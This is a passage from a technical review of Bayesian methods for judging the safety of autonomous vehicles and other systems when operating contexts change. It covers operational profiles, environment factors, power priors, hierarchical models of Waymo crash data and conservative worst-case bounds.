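The classical bound requires a record without failures and does not use earlier knowledge about the system. A Bayesian version can use road records that include accidents. Popov (2025), in *Why Black-Box Bayesian Safety Assessment of Autonomous Vehicles is Problematic*, objects to the usual Bayesian practice of giving a car one failure rate for all its miles. Under that practice, a million miles on quiet motorways support the same claim as a million miles in city traffic.

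Popov divides the ODD into operating conditions and gives each its own pfm. The assessor states a beta prior for each pfm and a Dirichlet prior for the profile. The Dirichlet is a distribution over sets of shares that add up to one. It has one parameter per condition, which acts like a count of miles already observed in that condition. For example, Dirichlet(10, 10, 40, 30, 10) gives expected shares of 10%, 10%, 40%, 30% and 10%, with about as much confidence as if the assessor had observed 100 miles of driving.

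The miles and accidents from new driving in each condition update the beta distribution for that condition's rate in the usual way. Only the miles update the profile, and they are added to the condition's Dirichlet parameter. To get the distribution of the overall pfm, Popov takes one possible profile at a time, finds the distribution of the weighted sum of the rates, and averages the results over the Dirichlet distribution. If beliefs about the profile are independent of beliefs about the rates, the mean overall pfm is each condition's expected share times its mean rate, summed over the conditions.

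In Popov's example, five cars drive a total of 500 miles without an accident. The figures are invented, and the accident rates are far higher than those of real cars.

| Condition | Prior for the rate | Miles driven | Expected share, before → after | Mean accidents per 1,000 miles, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Beta(2, 299) | 127 | 10% → 22.8% | 6.64 → 4.67 |
| 2 | Beta(2, 800) | 123 | 10% → 22.2% | 2.49 → 2.16 |
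| 3 | Beta(2, 1500) | 109 | 40% → 24.8% | 1.33 → 1.24 |
| 4 | Beta(2, 1000) | 76 | 30% → 17.7% | 2.00 → 1.86 |
| 5 | Beta(1, 400) | 65 | 10% → 12.5% | 2.49 → 2.15 |

The estimated rate falls in all five conditions, yet the overall mean rises from 0.00229 to 0.00245, and the assessor's confidence that the pfm is below 0.002 falls from 41% to 36%. This happens because the cars drove a quarter of their miles in condition 1, the most dangerous. Its expected share of miles more than doubles, which outweighs the fall in its accident rate. Under a model with a single rate for all miles, the confidence instead rises to 56%.

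Popov regards this as a warning about single-rate models, which cannot account for a car moving into more dangerous conditions. But the pessimistic result comes entirely from updating the profile. If the assessor keeps the original shares and updates only the accident rates, the mean falls to 0.00195. That is slightly lower than the single-rate model's mean of about 0.0020, because the cars drove 127 of the 500 miles in condition 1 instead of the 50 that the original profile implies. For the miles driven in each condition, the expected number of accidents under the priors was 1.6, and none occurred.

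In a variant of the example, one car has two accidents, one in condition 1 and one in condition 2. The mean rises to 0.0032 if the miles are also used to update the profile, but stays at 0.00229 if the profile is fixed, because two accidents are close to the number expected under the priors.

### Whether test miles predict future use

The same 500 miles can therefore lower or raise the forecast failure rate, depending on whether they are evidence about where the cars will drive later. For example, a robotaxi goes where its passengers ask to go, so last month's trips are a reasonable guide to next month's. If those trips show that the cars spend much more time in dangerous conditions than the operator expected, the forecast failure rate should rise even if there were no accidents.

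Test miles are different because the operator chooses them. A careful operator sends its cars into difficult conditions, as test padding calls for, and under Popov's update those miles would count as evidence that customers will drive there too. An operator could also nearly halve its predicted accident rate by avoiding the conditions in which its cars are most likely to crash. If the five cars had driven all 500 miles in condition 3, the safest, with no accidents, the mean pfm would fall to 0.0012 with the updated profile, but only to 0.0022 with the profile fixed.

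The size of the effect also depends on how firmly the assessor held the original profile. Popov's Dirichlet prior is equivalent to only 100 miles of observation, so 500 new miles outweigh it. If it had been equivalent to more than about 370 miles, the mean would have fallen. Counting each mile as a separate observation of the profile is questionable, because weather and traffic persist from one mile to the next. If a fleet drives 10,000 miles in one wet week, those miles provide a lot of evidence about how it performs in rain but very little about how often it rains. Popov mentions an alternative that could represent this persistence, in which the car stays in each condition for a while before moving to another.

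He also warns that the profile in testing may be quite different from the profile after deployment. His model can allow for this because it updates the profile and the accident rates in separate steps, which can use different data. For a move from City A to City B, miles driven in City A are evidence about the car's accident rate in each condition, but not about how often those conditions occur in City B, so the profile has to come from City B data.

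### Fleet data for the rates, local data for the profile

Popov bases a monitoring scheme on this separation in a companion paper, *Dynamic safety assessment of Autonomous Vehicle based on Multivariate Bayesian Inference (DyAVSA)* (2025). Every car reports its miles and accidents in each condition to the manufacturer, which adds them up and sends the updated accident rates to the fleet. Each car then combines the fleet's rates with a profile it has learned from its own driving.

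Of the five cars, car 1 drove 7 of its 100 miles in condition 1, while car 3 drove 45. Combining the fleet's accident rates with each car's own profile gives a mean pfm of 0.0019 for car 1 and 0.0026 for car 3. Using only each car's own record gives 0.0021 and 0.0030. These figures are higher because a single car's 100 miles lower the estimated rates less than the fleet's 500 do. Popov suggests that a manufacturer could use such results to warn only the cars that operate in dangerous conditions, instead of recalling the whole fleet.

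The same method applies to a region where the manufacturer's cars have driven little or not at all. Popov proposes that the manufacturer estimate the region's profile from data on human-driven vehicles and combine it with the fleet's accident rates. Suppose City A has shares of 10%, 20%, 40%, 25% and 5% for the five conditions, and City B has 40%, 20%, 10%, 25% and 5%. With the rates from the 500 accident-free miles, the mean pfm is 0.0020 in City A and 0.0030 in City B. The assessor can represent doubt about City B's profile with a Dirichlet distribution, choosing parameters with a low total if the local data are poor. A low total widens the distribution of the pfm without changing its mean.

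The fleet's accident rates don't help estimate the rate in conditions where the fleet has never driven. Popov gives the example of polar regions for a manufacturer whose cars have driven only in moderate climates. Also, if a car misjudges which condition it is in, its miles will be counted toward the wrong rate. Popov has not tried the scheme on real data. He searched American, British and German accident databases for a suitable dataset, but none recorded the necessary detail.

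### When failure rates are related

Popov assumes that beliefs about the accident rates in different conditions are independent, so learning that a car performs badly in rain does not change the assessor's opinion of how it performs in darkness. He accepts that this may be hard to justify, because a single fault can cause accidents in several conditions. A camera that handles low contrast badly, for example, would make a car less safe in both rain and darkness.

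He tested the assumption by giving every pair of accident rates the same correlation. He joined the five priors with a Gaussian copula, a standard way to correlate distributions without changing any one of them, and kept the profile at its original expected shares. The mean overall pfm stays at 0.0023, but the uncertainty about it grows.

| Correlation between rates | Variance of the overall pfm | Standard deviation |
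|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.63 × 10^-6 | 0.0008 |
| 0.5 | 1.67 × 10^-6 | 0.0013 |
| 0.9 | 2.59 × 10^-6 | 0.0016 |

When failure rates are independent across conditions, an unexpectedly high rate in one tends to be offset by a low rate in another, whereas correlated rates are more likely to be high together. Assuming independence when the rates are correlated therefore underestimates the chance of a very high overall pfm, which matters to an assessor who needs high confidence in a bound.

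Popov suggests that manufacturers or owners could add correlation to be conservative. This is safe only before there are driving data. After that, correlation also lets a good record in easy conditions lower the estimated accident rate in hard ones. An assessor who assumed a correlation of 0.9 could become confident about driving in rain after a million miles in sunshine. Popov's test does not include this effect, because he applied the correlation to distributions he had already updated separately. He also notes that the correlation is hard to measure, because it describes an assessor's beliefs, which a fleet cannot record.

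Bishop and Povyakalo's bound holds for any combination of failure rates, so it needs no assumption about how they are related, but the result is much weaker. For Popov's 500 accident-free miles and the original profile, their formula gives a 95% bound of 0.012, about five times Popov's Bayesian mean before any driving. Most of the information in Popov's result comes from his five priors, which together are equivalent to observing nine accidents in about 4,000 miles. An assessor who wants the stronger claim has to justify those priors.

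### The cost of narrower conditions

Splitting rain into light and heavy left less evidence for each. Narrower types also make the classical bound more sensitive to errors in the profile. If a tester divides the demands into m equally common types and one type's share in use is Δp higher than expected, the scale factor is 1 + mΔp. An error of one percentage point raises the bound by 10% when there are 10 types and multiplies it by 11 when there are 1,000.

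In a Bayesian model with a separate prior for each type of demand, the priors can outweigh the data when there are many types. Suppose a system meets 100,000 demands without a failure and the assessor gives every type an even prior, Beta(1, 1). With a single type, the posterior mean probability of failure on demand (pfd) is 0.00001. With 10 equally common types it is 0.0001, and with 1,000 it is 0.01, although the record is the same. A thousand independent even priors together amount to near-certainty that the overall pfd is close to one half, because high and low rates average out, even though each prior alone favours no particular rate. The assessor therefore has to check what the separate priors imply for the whole system before using them.

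*CUBICS* (Herd, Kelly and Trapp, 2026), a recent method for machine-learning components, shows the problem in real data. It divides the ODD into situations, such as "rainy, night", and counts a component's successes and failures in each. It expresses the results as opinions in Subjective Logic, a calculus that divides an assessor's opinion into belief, disbelief and uncertainty. With r successes and s failures, the uncertainty is 2/(r + s + 2), and the opinion is equivalent to a beta distribution. If it is uncertain which situation the system was in, CUBICS splits the observation between the possible situations. For example, a failure that has a 0.8 probability of having occurred in rain adds 0.8 to the failure count for rain and 0.2 to the count for dry weather. CUBICS then combines the results for all situations, with weights, into one overall result.

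Herd and colleagues first simulated 5,000 operating cycles in eight situations with known failure rates, and the estimates converged on the true values. They then trained an object detector, YOLOv12-Large, on BDD100K, which contains 100,000 annotated driving images. They tested the detector on the 10,000 validation images and recorded, for each person in them, whether it found that person.

| Situation | People found | People missed | Estimated detection rate | Uncertainty |
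|---|---|---|---|---|
| All images together | 16,101 | 8,549 | 65.3% | 0.0001 |
| Clear, daytime | 2,758 | 1,484 | 65.0% | 0.0005 |
| Rainy, night | 218 | 157 | 58.1% | 0.0053 |
| Foggy, dawn or dusk | 5 | 17 | 25.0% | 0.0833 |

The overall figure doesn't show the very poor result in fog, which is based on only 22 people. Recombining the results from all the situations gives 65.3% again, but with an uncertainty of 0.0017, about 21 times that of the pooled estimate. By the formula for uncertainty, this is equivalent to about 1,150 observations instead of 24,650.

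Herd and colleagues conclude that the pooled estimate may be overconfident, which is a fair criticism if the detector will work in a different mix of situations. If future images come from the same mix and detections are independent, a single success rate describes them correctly, and pooling does not understate the uncertainty. The experiment doesn't test a change of mix, because the share of each situation comes from the same images as the detection rates, which is also why the two overall figures agree exactly. With equal numbers of people in clear daytime and rainy night images, the same estimates would give an overall detection rate of 61.6%.

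Estimates for situations with few data are also sensitive to labelling errors. Herd and colleagues moved increasing amounts of clear-daytime evidence into other situations and found that even small amounts visibly affected the estimate for fog. They judge the method robust to realistic errors, but their own counts give reason to doubt this. If 1% of the clear-daytime detections were mislabelled "foggy, dawn or dusk", the estimate for fog would rise from 25% to about 51%. The stated uncertainty would fall from 0.083 to 0.030, making the less accurate estimate appear better supported.

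For the rarest situations, the estimate depends mostly on the prior. The images contained one truck on a foggy night, and the detector missed it. CUBICS estimates the detection rate for that situation at 33%, because the prior pulls the estimate from zero towards 50%. As the description of the ODD becomes more detailed, more situations have this little data. Ten conditions with three possible values each produce 59,049 combinations, more than twice the number of people in the validation images. Herd and colleagues suggest hierarchical or factored models of the situations, so that the assessor does not have to estimate the rate for each combination from that combination's data alone.

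## Using the old record as a prior: environment factors, discounted data and hierarchical models

Dividing demands into ever narrower types eventually leaves too little evidence about each type. The assessor can instead keep A's record whole and turn it into a prior for X_B that is wide enough to allow for the differences between the contexts. Designers of military electronics do this by multiplying the old failure rate by a factor for the new environment, clinical statisticians by giving old data less weight, and nuclear risk analysts by treating each plant as one of a population of plants with different failure rates.

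The gamma distribution makes these methods easy to compare. It is the conjugate prior for a rate of failures per hour, as the beta distribution is for a probability of failure per demand. If the prior is Gamma(α, β) and the equipment fails k times in T hours, the posterior is Gamma(α+k, β+T), with a mean of (α+k)/(β+T). So α acts like a number of earlier failures, and β like the hours in which they occurred. The calculation assumes that failures occur independently and at a constant rate, so that their number follows a Poisson distribution.

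Suppose a controller has failed 5 times in 100,000 hours in A and has run for 10,000 hours in B. The assessor starts from Gamma(0.5, 0), a conventional choice without earlier evidence. Updating on the record from A gives Gamma(5.5, 100,000), with a mean of 5.5 × 10^-5 failures per hour.

### Multiplying by an environment factor

The US military handbook MIL-HDBK-217 predicts how often an electronic part will fail by multiplying a base rate by a series of correction factors:

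λ = λ_b × π_Q × π_E × π_A × …

The base rate λ_b depends on temperature. The factors allow for the part's quality (π_Q), its environment (π_E) and the stress of its application (π_A), as Electronic Design's *MIL-HDBK-217 vs. HALT/HASS* explains. If only the environment differs between A and B, everything else cancels and

X_B = X_A × f, where f = π_E(B)/π_E(A).

With f = 2, the controller's prior for B is Gamma(5.5, 50,000), because halving the hours doubles the rate. Its mean is 1.1 × 10^-4 and its 95% upper limit is 2.0 × 10^-4. The method assumes that the new environment changes only how often the same kinds of failure occur. It cannot account for a failure like that of Ariane 501, which could not happen in the old context, because multiplying a rate of zero by f still gives zero.

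The handbook's compilers first estimated failure rates by fitting a line through field failure data, according to an appendix by the National Academies. An early edition listed 0.4 failures per million hours for every monolithic integrated circuit, whatever its environment, according to the trade magazine Electronics Cooling. Later compilers used regression to derive separate factors for quality and environment, which treated the two as independent. But buyers tended to put better parts into harsher environments, so the data could not cleanly separate their effects.

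The categories are also broad. *MIL-HDBK-217F Notice 1* records a cut in the number of environments from 27 to 14. For equipment that passes through several of them, SQC Online, a quality-engineering site, advises calculating each stage separately, such as a spacecraft's launch and its time in orbit. The factor differs between types of part, so one number for a whole controller is an average over its components. A Korean study, *MIL-HDBK-217F의 환경인자 분석을 통한 환경변환계수 추정* (2011), used the handbook's factors for many components to estimate conversions between environments. The conversion from helicopters to missile launch was the most consistent across components, and others fitted less well.

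Waymo's injury-crash rates show how inaccurate an environment factor can be if an operator bases it on human drivers' crashes. The table compares the ratio of human drivers' crash rates in two cities with the ratio of Waymo's rates in the same cities.

| Move from Phoenix to | Factor from human crash rates | Ratio of Waymo's crash rates |
|---|---|---|
| San Francisco Bay Area | 3.4 | 1.2 |
| Los Angeles | 1.3 | 1.5 |
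| Austin | 1.7 | 0.9 |
| Atlanta | 3.3 | 1.4 |

The Atlanta ratio is based on only about seven Waymo crashes, but the San Francisco ratio is much more certain, and the factor there is nearly three times too high. An operator might accept a factor that is too high, but the one for Los Angeles is too low. The typical error across the four moves is about twofold.

An assessor who enters f as an exact number leaves this error out of the claim. Suppose instead that f is lognormal with a median of 2 and a log standard deviation of 0.7, which gives it a 95% chance of lying between 0.5 and 8. The controller's mean rate in B then rises from 11 × 10^-5 to 14 × 10^-5, and the 95% upper limit nearly doubles, from 2.0 × 10^-4 to 3.9 × 10^-4. More hours in A would lower that limit only slightly, because even if the rate in A were known to be exactly 5.5 × 10^-5, the limit for B would still be 3.5 × 10^-4.

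### Counting part of the old record

Statisticians planning a clinical trial often have data from earlier trials of the standard treatment. Using those data at full weight can bias the result if the patients or the care have changed, while discarding them means recruiting more patients. In 2000 Joseph Ibrahim and Ming-Hui Chen proposed a compromise, the power prior, which Chen, Santos and colleagues (2026), in *From priors to performance*, review along with its successors. The analyst raises the likelihood of the old data to a power a between 0 and 1:

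prior for x ∝ L_A(x)^a × π_0(x).

Here L_A(x) is the probability of A's record if the true rate were x, and π_0 is the starting prior. Setting a to 0 discards the old record, and setting it to 1 pools that record with the new one as if both came from the same context. For the controller, the prior for B is Gamma(0.5 + 5a, 100,000a). With a = 0.2, the 5 failures in 100,000 hours count as 1 failure in 20,000 hours.

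The table shows the posterior for B after 10,000 hours there, first with no failures and then with three.

| Power a | Mean, no failures in B | 95% upper limit | Mean, 3 failures in B | 95% upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 × 10^-5 | 1.9 × 10^-4 | 3.5 × 10^-4 | 7.0 × 10^-4 |
| 0.2 | 5 × 10^-5 | 1.3 × 10^-4 | 1.5 × 10^-4 | 2.8 × 10^-4 |
| 1 | 5 × 10^-5 | 0.9 × 10^-4 | 0.8 × 10^-4 | 1.3 × 10^-4 |

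When B has no failures, the mean is the same for every value of a. This is a coincidence of the figures, since with a = 0 the mean comes entirely from the half-failure in the starting prior. The old record only narrows the distribution, and full pooling cuts the upper limit by more than half.

The three failures in B are a warning because the observed failure rate there is six times the rate in A. If the controller were no different in B, the chance of three or more failures would have been about 2.5%. Full pooling hides this warning by adding 3 failures in 10,000 hours to 5 failures in 100,000. The pooled upper limit of 1.3 × 10^-4 is less than half the rate observed in B. If the requirement is a rate below 10^-4, an assessor who pools the records is 82% confident that the controller meets it, whereas one who uses only B's record is 4% confident.

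Discounting reduces the weight of the old record but leaves its failure rate unchanged. An assessor who expects B to be harsher also needs an environment factor, f, which makes the prior Gamma(0.5 + 5a, 100,000a/f). Here f represents the expected difference between the contexts, and a represents doubt about how well A's record predicts B once the assessor has allowed for that difference.

### Setting the power in advance

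*A Study on the Power Parameter in Power Prior Bayesian Analysis* (2022) distinguishes powers that experts choose beforehand from powers that depend on how much the old and new data conflict. An expert who chooses a = 0.2 is judging that five hours in A count as one hour in B. That judgement can't hold for records of every length. If the controller had run for 10 million hours in A, they would count as 2 million hours in B, which no realistic amount of running in B could outweigh.

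Reznik (2026), in *The Optimal Discounting Parameter of the Power Prior under Predictive Log-Loss*, derives the power that gives the best predictions of the new data on average:

a* = d / (2N_0 D + d).

Here d is the number of unknown parameters (one for the controller), N_0 is the size of the old record and D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence per observation, which measures how much the two contexts differ. If the contexts are the same, D is zero and the best power is 1. If they differ at all, the best power falls as the old record grows, and the borrowed evidence never exceeds d/(2D) observations.

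In one of Reznik's exact calculations, the probability of success is 0.3 in the old context and 0.5 in the new one, and 1,000 old trials are best counted as five or six. For the controller, if the failure rate in B were twice that in A, the best power would be about 0.25, and even an unlimited record from A would count as no more than about 33,000 hours. If the rate in B were five times as high, the best power would be 0.04. The figures for the controller are rough, because the formula is a large-sample approximation except in a few simple models, and the controller has failed only five times.

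The formula requires the assessor to know how different A and B are, which is what the assessor was trying to find out. Reznik replies that a rough estimate is enough, because even doubling the best power lowers the probability that the forecast gives to the new data by only about 14% on average. But the formula selects the power that predicts most accurately, and for a safety assessor a forecast that is too low is worse than one that is too high. That is a reason to choose a lower power, at least when A has the better record.

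An assessor who wants to rely less on A should discount the whole record rather than keep a random part of it at full weight. Reznik shows that discounting predicts better for the same amount of borrowing, partly because the whole record gives a more precise estimate of the old rate. Selecting data by relevance can still help, and Chen and colleagues recommend picking out the earlier patients who most resemble the new ones before discounting, since discounting alone may correct too little. They still discount because matching covers only the patients' recorded characteristics. An engineer could likewise reweight A's record to B's operational profile and use the discount a for differences that the profile misses.

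### Letting evidence from B set the power

The alternative is to give the power *a* its own prior and update it with the data from B. Statisticians call this the normalised power prior, after a constant that stops A's data from influencing the prior for *a*. Pawel, Aust and Held (2022) proved in *Normalized power priors always discount historical data* that the estimated power does not approach 1 as both records grow, even when the two contexts agree, although statisticians had expected it to. Shen and colleagues (2023) proved in *Optimal Priors for the Discounting Parameter of the Normalized Power Prior* that, for a wide class of regression models, it falls to zero if there is any discrepancy. Reznik considers the fall to zero correct, since the best power also tends to zero while the borrowed evidence stays finite, but regards the failure to reach 1 as a real loss.

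Other priors respond to conflict more directly. In a commensurate prior, the logarithm of X_B has a normal distribution centred on the logarithm of X_A, and the data help determine its precision (one divided by the variance). Chen and colleagues describe a default in which the precision is either close to 200 or between about 0 and 3. A precision of 200 keeps the two failure rates within about 15% of each other with 95% probability, while a precision of 1 allows a sevenfold difference. They warn analysts to re-examine these defaults for each problem.

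A robust mixture prior combines the prior from A, with weight γ, and a vague prior, with weight 1−γ. After the data from B arrive, the weight on A's record becomes

γ′ = γ m_A / (γ m_A + (1−γ) m_V),

where m_A and m_V are the probabilities of B's data under the prior from A and under the vague prior. If the old record predicted the new data badly, it loses weight.

The controller example shows how little these methods can learn from a short record. The estimated-power calculation treats every value of a from 0 to 1 as equally likely beforehand, and the mixture calculation sets γ to 0.5. Both need a starting prior that integrates to one, so they use Gamma(0.5, 10,000) instead of Gamma(0.5, 0), which does not.

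| Failures in 10,000 hours in B | Mean of the estimated power | Mixture weight on A's record |
|---|---|---|
| Before any data | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0 | 0.49 | 0.46 |
| 1 | 0.52 | 0.63 |
| 3 | 0.46 | 0.42 |
| 5 | 0.30 | 0.11 |

Zero or one failure in B barely changes the estimated power, because either result is unsurprising whether or not B resembles A. At A's observed rate, 10,000 hours produce half a failure on average, and the chance of seeing none is 61%. If B's rate were twice A's, that chance would still be 37%, and if it were four times A's, 14%. The controller would have to run for 100,000 hours in B to expect even five failures at A's rate, and by then B's own record would be as long as A's. The assessor therefore can't tell from the data how much to borrow from A while B's record is short, which is when borrowing is most needed.

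The choice of vague prior can matter more than the data. With no failures in B, the weight on A's record falls slightly, to 0.46, because this vague prior favours low rates and so predicts zero failures better than A's record does. With the vaguer Gamma(0.5, 1,000), the weight would instead rise to 0.66. With Gamma(0.5, 1), which is vaguer still, the weight would be 0.86 even after three failures in B, because that prior spreads its probability over such high failure rates that it predicts three failures worse than A's record does. An assessor who chose it out of caution would lose the protection that the mixture is meant to provide.

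### Treating contexts as a population

Nuclear risk analysts have many plants with similar pumps, valves and generators, and few failures at any one plant. They often use a hierarchical model, in which each plant i has its own failure rate X_i and all the rates come from one population:

X_i ~ Gamma(α, β), and k_i ~ Poisson(X_i T_i).

Here α and β describe how the rate varies between plants, and the analyst estimates them from the failures and hours of every plant. The resulting distribution is the prior for a new plant, and the analyst updates it with that plant's own record. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's handbook on parameter estimation, NUREG/CR-6823, covers this approach.

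Suppose the population of contexts for the controller turns out to be Gamma(1.5, 30,000), with a mean of 5 × 10^-5. After T hours in B, the posterior mean is

Z × (k/T) + (1−Z) × (α/β), where Z = T/(T+β).

With 10,000 hours in B, Z is 0.25, so B's own rate gets a quarter of the weight and the population mean gets the rest. Three failures in those hours give a posterior mean of 11 × 10^-5. The more the contexts differ, the smaller β is for a given mean, and the sooner B's own rate outweighs the population mean.

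Analysts differ in how they handle uncertainty about α and β. The full hierarchical method gives α and β their own prior, which used to make the calculation difficult. Stan Kaplan's two-stage method replaced the integrals with sums over a grid of values. Empirical Bayes methods choose the α and β that best fit the data and then treat them as known. This can give badly wrong results when there are few contexts. For the controller, with 5 failures in A and none in B, the best-fitting population has no spread, because the two records are compatible with a single rate. The method would then pool A and B completely, only because B's record was too short to show a difference.

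A hierarchical model assumes that the contexts are exchangeable, meaning that the assessor's beliefs about their failure rates would be the same if someone shuffled their names. Nothing known beforehand can mark B as better or worse than the others. The rates may still differ, whereas full pooling treats them as equal. If the assessor knows that B is hotter or busier, the model has to include that as a covariate or an environment factor, and the contexts need to be exchangeable only after that adjustment. Cities are not exchangeable if an operator opens first in those that best suit its cars, because the next city is then worse than a typical member of the population.

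A test for equal rates checks whether pooling is reasonable. Suppose A had 5 failures and B had 3, with B accounting for one eleventh of the total hours. If the rates were equal, the chance of at least 3 of the 8 failures occurring in B would be about 3%, so pooling looks doubtful. To test exchangeability, the analyst can leave out each old context in turn, forecast its failures from the others, and check whether the forecasts are wide enough to cover the actual counts. Neither test can show that a context with no record belongs to the population.

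The spread of the population also determines how much A's record is worth. *ANPP* (2024), on borrowing from several clinical datasets, describes a correspondence between power priors and hierarchical models for normal data. Treating the logarithm of the failure rate as roughly normal, with A as the only source, gives

a = 1 / (1 + 2kσ²),

where k is the number of failures in A and σ is the standard deviation of the log rate between contexts. With five failures, a power of 0.2 corresponds to a σ of 0.63, so that a typical context differs from the population median by a factor of nearly two. With 500 failures and the same σ, the power would be 0.0025. A's record would count as about one failure in both cases, and no record from A alone could ever count as more than 1.25. To learn more about B without running there, the assessor needs other contexts.

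### Robotaxi crashes in four cities

Actuaries face this problem when they insure a driverless car service that is opening in a new city. Jang (2026), in *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift*, applied hierarchical models to 648 Waymo crashes that the company reported to the US road safety regulator between June 2025 and April 2026. The count includes minor crashes and those that other drivers caused. Jang's simplest model weights each city's own crash rate by Z, as in the controller example.

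| City | Crashes | Estimated miles (millions) | Own rate per million miles | Weight Z | Combined rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| San Francisco | 254 | 36.4 | 6.98 | 0.39 | 6.14 |
| Phoenix | 134 | 46.6 | 2.90 | 0.46 | 4.37 |
| Los Angeles | 186 | 25.7 | 7.23 | 0.32 | 6.11 |
| Austin | 74 | 7.3 | 10.15 | 0.12 | 6.12 |

Austin has the highest rate but the fewest miles, so its estimate moves most of the way to the overall rate of 5.59. A city would need about 56 million miles for its own record to get half the weight. The mileage figures are uncertain because Jang divided Waymo's total according to each city's share of all miles through December 2025. Austin had about 10.8 million miles by then and 21.1 million by June 2026, so the 7.3 million miles assigned to it for the study period is probably too low. Its true rate is therefore probably lower than the table shows.

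Jang then fitted a fuller Bayesian model with effects for the city, the software version and six features of the driving conditions, such as rain and junction density. To test it, Jang left out each city in turn and forecast its crashes from the other three. Models that let cities differ did far better than one that pooled them, with a total log-likelihood of about −28 against −133. Most of the gap came from Phoenix, whose rate is well below the others, because the pooled model made no allowance for a city being different.

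Four cities are too few to estimate how much cities differ. Jang's prior for the between-city standard deviation of the log rate had a mean of 0.40 and a standard deviation of 0.30. After 648 crashes, the posterior mean and standard deviation were 0.38 and 0.29. Six features are more than enough to account for the differences between four cities, so the crash data added almost no information about the remaining variation. Jang had first tried a prior twice as wide, but its forecasts for new cities spanned several orders of magnitude. The uncertainty in forecasts for new cities therefore depended heavily on the choice of prior, which Jang could not check against the data.

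The difficulty would remain with a simpler model. The log rates of the four cities have a standard deviation of 0.53. Even if those rates were exact, a 95% confidence interval for the population standard deviation would run from 0.3 to 2.0, so more miles in the same four cities would not narrow it. At the lower end, a new city would probably be within a factor of 1.8 of the typical rate, and at the upper end within a factor of 50. With twelve cities and the same observed spread, the interval would run from 0.38 to 0.91, and the factors would be 2.1 and 5.9.

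Jang also tried to borrow more from similar cities, using a similarity score based on roads, population and crashes among human drivers. Boston and San Francisco, for example, score 0.87, where 1 means identical. This did not improve the forecasts for the four cities. In simulations where the score did describe how crash rates vary, a test needed about twelve cities to have an 80% chance of detecting its advantage over a simpler measure of distance. The score itself is also open to doubt, because Waymo's crash rates do not rise and fall with those of human drivers. Even if the score were valid, borrowing from a single city with a score of 0.87 would leave about half of the between-city standard deviation in the forecast.

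A more basic problem is that Jang's formula for new cities leaves out the effect of the software version, which multiplies the rate by about six for the version involved in nearly all the crashes. The resulting median rates are 0.68 crashes per million miles for Miami, 0.98 for Denver and 1.18 for Boston, all far below the lowest rate in any of the four existing cities. Including the effect would raise the medians to roughly 4 to 7, in line with the existing cities. The uncertainty would still be very large, since the 95% interval for Miami runs from 0.045 to 11.3 before the correction. An assessor who cannot defend a single prior for the spread can instead calculate the lowest confidence that a set of priors allows, as Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues do.

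## Worst-case bounds from a belief that the new context is no worse

An assessor rarely knows enough to justify a complete prior distribution. Suppose engineers aim to build a driverless car 100 times safer than human drivers, whose fatality rate in the RAND data was 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. Their engineering goal ε is a pfm of 1.09 × 10^-10. From simulations and checks on the car's safety subsystems, the assessor is 90% confident that the car meets this goal. This judgement fixes only one point of the prior, but applying Bayes' theorem requires the whole distribution.

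A convenient choice is Beta(1, b), with b large enough to put 90% of the probability below the goal. Under this prior, the probability that the car is more dangerous than a human driver is 10^-100 before it has driven a mile, so no road testing is needed to show that it is at least as safe. Everything the assessor said is equally consistent with a prior that puts 90% of the probability below the goal and the other 10% just above the human rate.

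A record with many failures would soon show which prior was wrong, but a failure-free record is much less informative. A car as dangerous as a human driver has a 47% chance of driving 69 million miles without a death, and a car that just meets the goal has a 99% chance. After that many miles without a death, the odds in favour of the safer car are therefore only about twice the prior odds.

Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, show how much confidence can come from the unjustified part of a prior. With an even prior, 4,602 failure-free demands give a 99% probability that the software will also handle the next 46. They then kept only the probabilities that this prior gives to a pfd below 10^-6, between 10^-6 and 10^-4, and above 10^-4. The least favourable prior with the same three probabilities requires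 46,861 failure-free demands. The tenfold difference comes entirely from how the even prior spreads its probability within those ranges, and an assessor who chose the prior for convenience cannot defend that spread.

In conservative Bayesian inference (CBI), the assessor states only the beliefs that the evidence justifies, treats them as constraints on the prior, and reports the lowest posterior confidence given by any prior that satisfies them. Bishop and colleagues introduced the method in 2011, noting that experts find it hard to state even one or two points of a distribution. The worst-case prior usually puts all its probability on a few isolated values. Salako and Muhammad stress that this prior does not represent the assessor's actual beliefs, which are the stated constraints. If the assessor can justify more constraints, fewer priors satisfy them, and the result moves towards that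 of an ordinary Bayesian calculation.

### The worst case in one context

Zhao and colleagues apply CBI to a car in a single city. The assessor states two beliefs about the pfm X:

P(X ≤ ε) = θ and P(X ≥ p_l) = 1.

The lower limit p_l, here 10^-15, allows for tyre or engine failures that would cause deaths however good the software was. The car then drives n miles without a death, and the assessor wants to find the lowest possible confidence that X is no higher than a required bound p, which must be above ε.

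Confidence is lowest when the values of X that meet the bound are as unlikely as possible to produce the clean record, and the values that miss it are as likely as possible to produce it. The probability θ has to lie at or below ε, and within that range a clean record is least likely at ε itself. The remaining 1−θ can lie anywhere above ε. The worst place for it is just above p, where the car misses the bound by the smallest margin and has the best chance of a clean record. The worst-case prior therefore has two points, and the confidence is

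θ(1−ε)^n / [θ(1−ε)^n + (1−θ)(1−p)^n].

The odds that the car meets the bound start at θ/(1−θ), and n clean miles multiply them by about e^(n(p−ε)). A confidence of 95% corresponds to odds of 19 to 1. With θ = 0.9, the odds start at 9 to 1 and have to rise by a factor of 2.1, which takes 69 million clean miles if p is the human rate. With θ = 0.1, they start at 1 to 9 and have to rise by a factor of 171, which takes 476 million clean miles for the same p.

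The failure-free rule requires 275 million miles for the same bound, so a worst-case calculation can require either more or less driving than the classical one. The two requirements are equal when θ is about 0.49. The 69 million figure is low because the assessor is already 90% confident and the miles raise that only to 95%, so someone who doubts the initial belief has little reason to accept the result.

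The required mileage rises steeply for bounds close to the goal. With θ = 0.9, a bound of 1.2 × 10^-10 takes 68 billion miles, compared with 25 billion under the failure-free rule. For any bound below ε, the confidence is zero however far the car drives, because the assessor has not ruled out a pfm of exactly ε. The first version of Bishop and colleagues' method had the same limit, and they thought most experts would find it too pessimistic. An expert who gives some probability to the system having no faults can avoid this limit.

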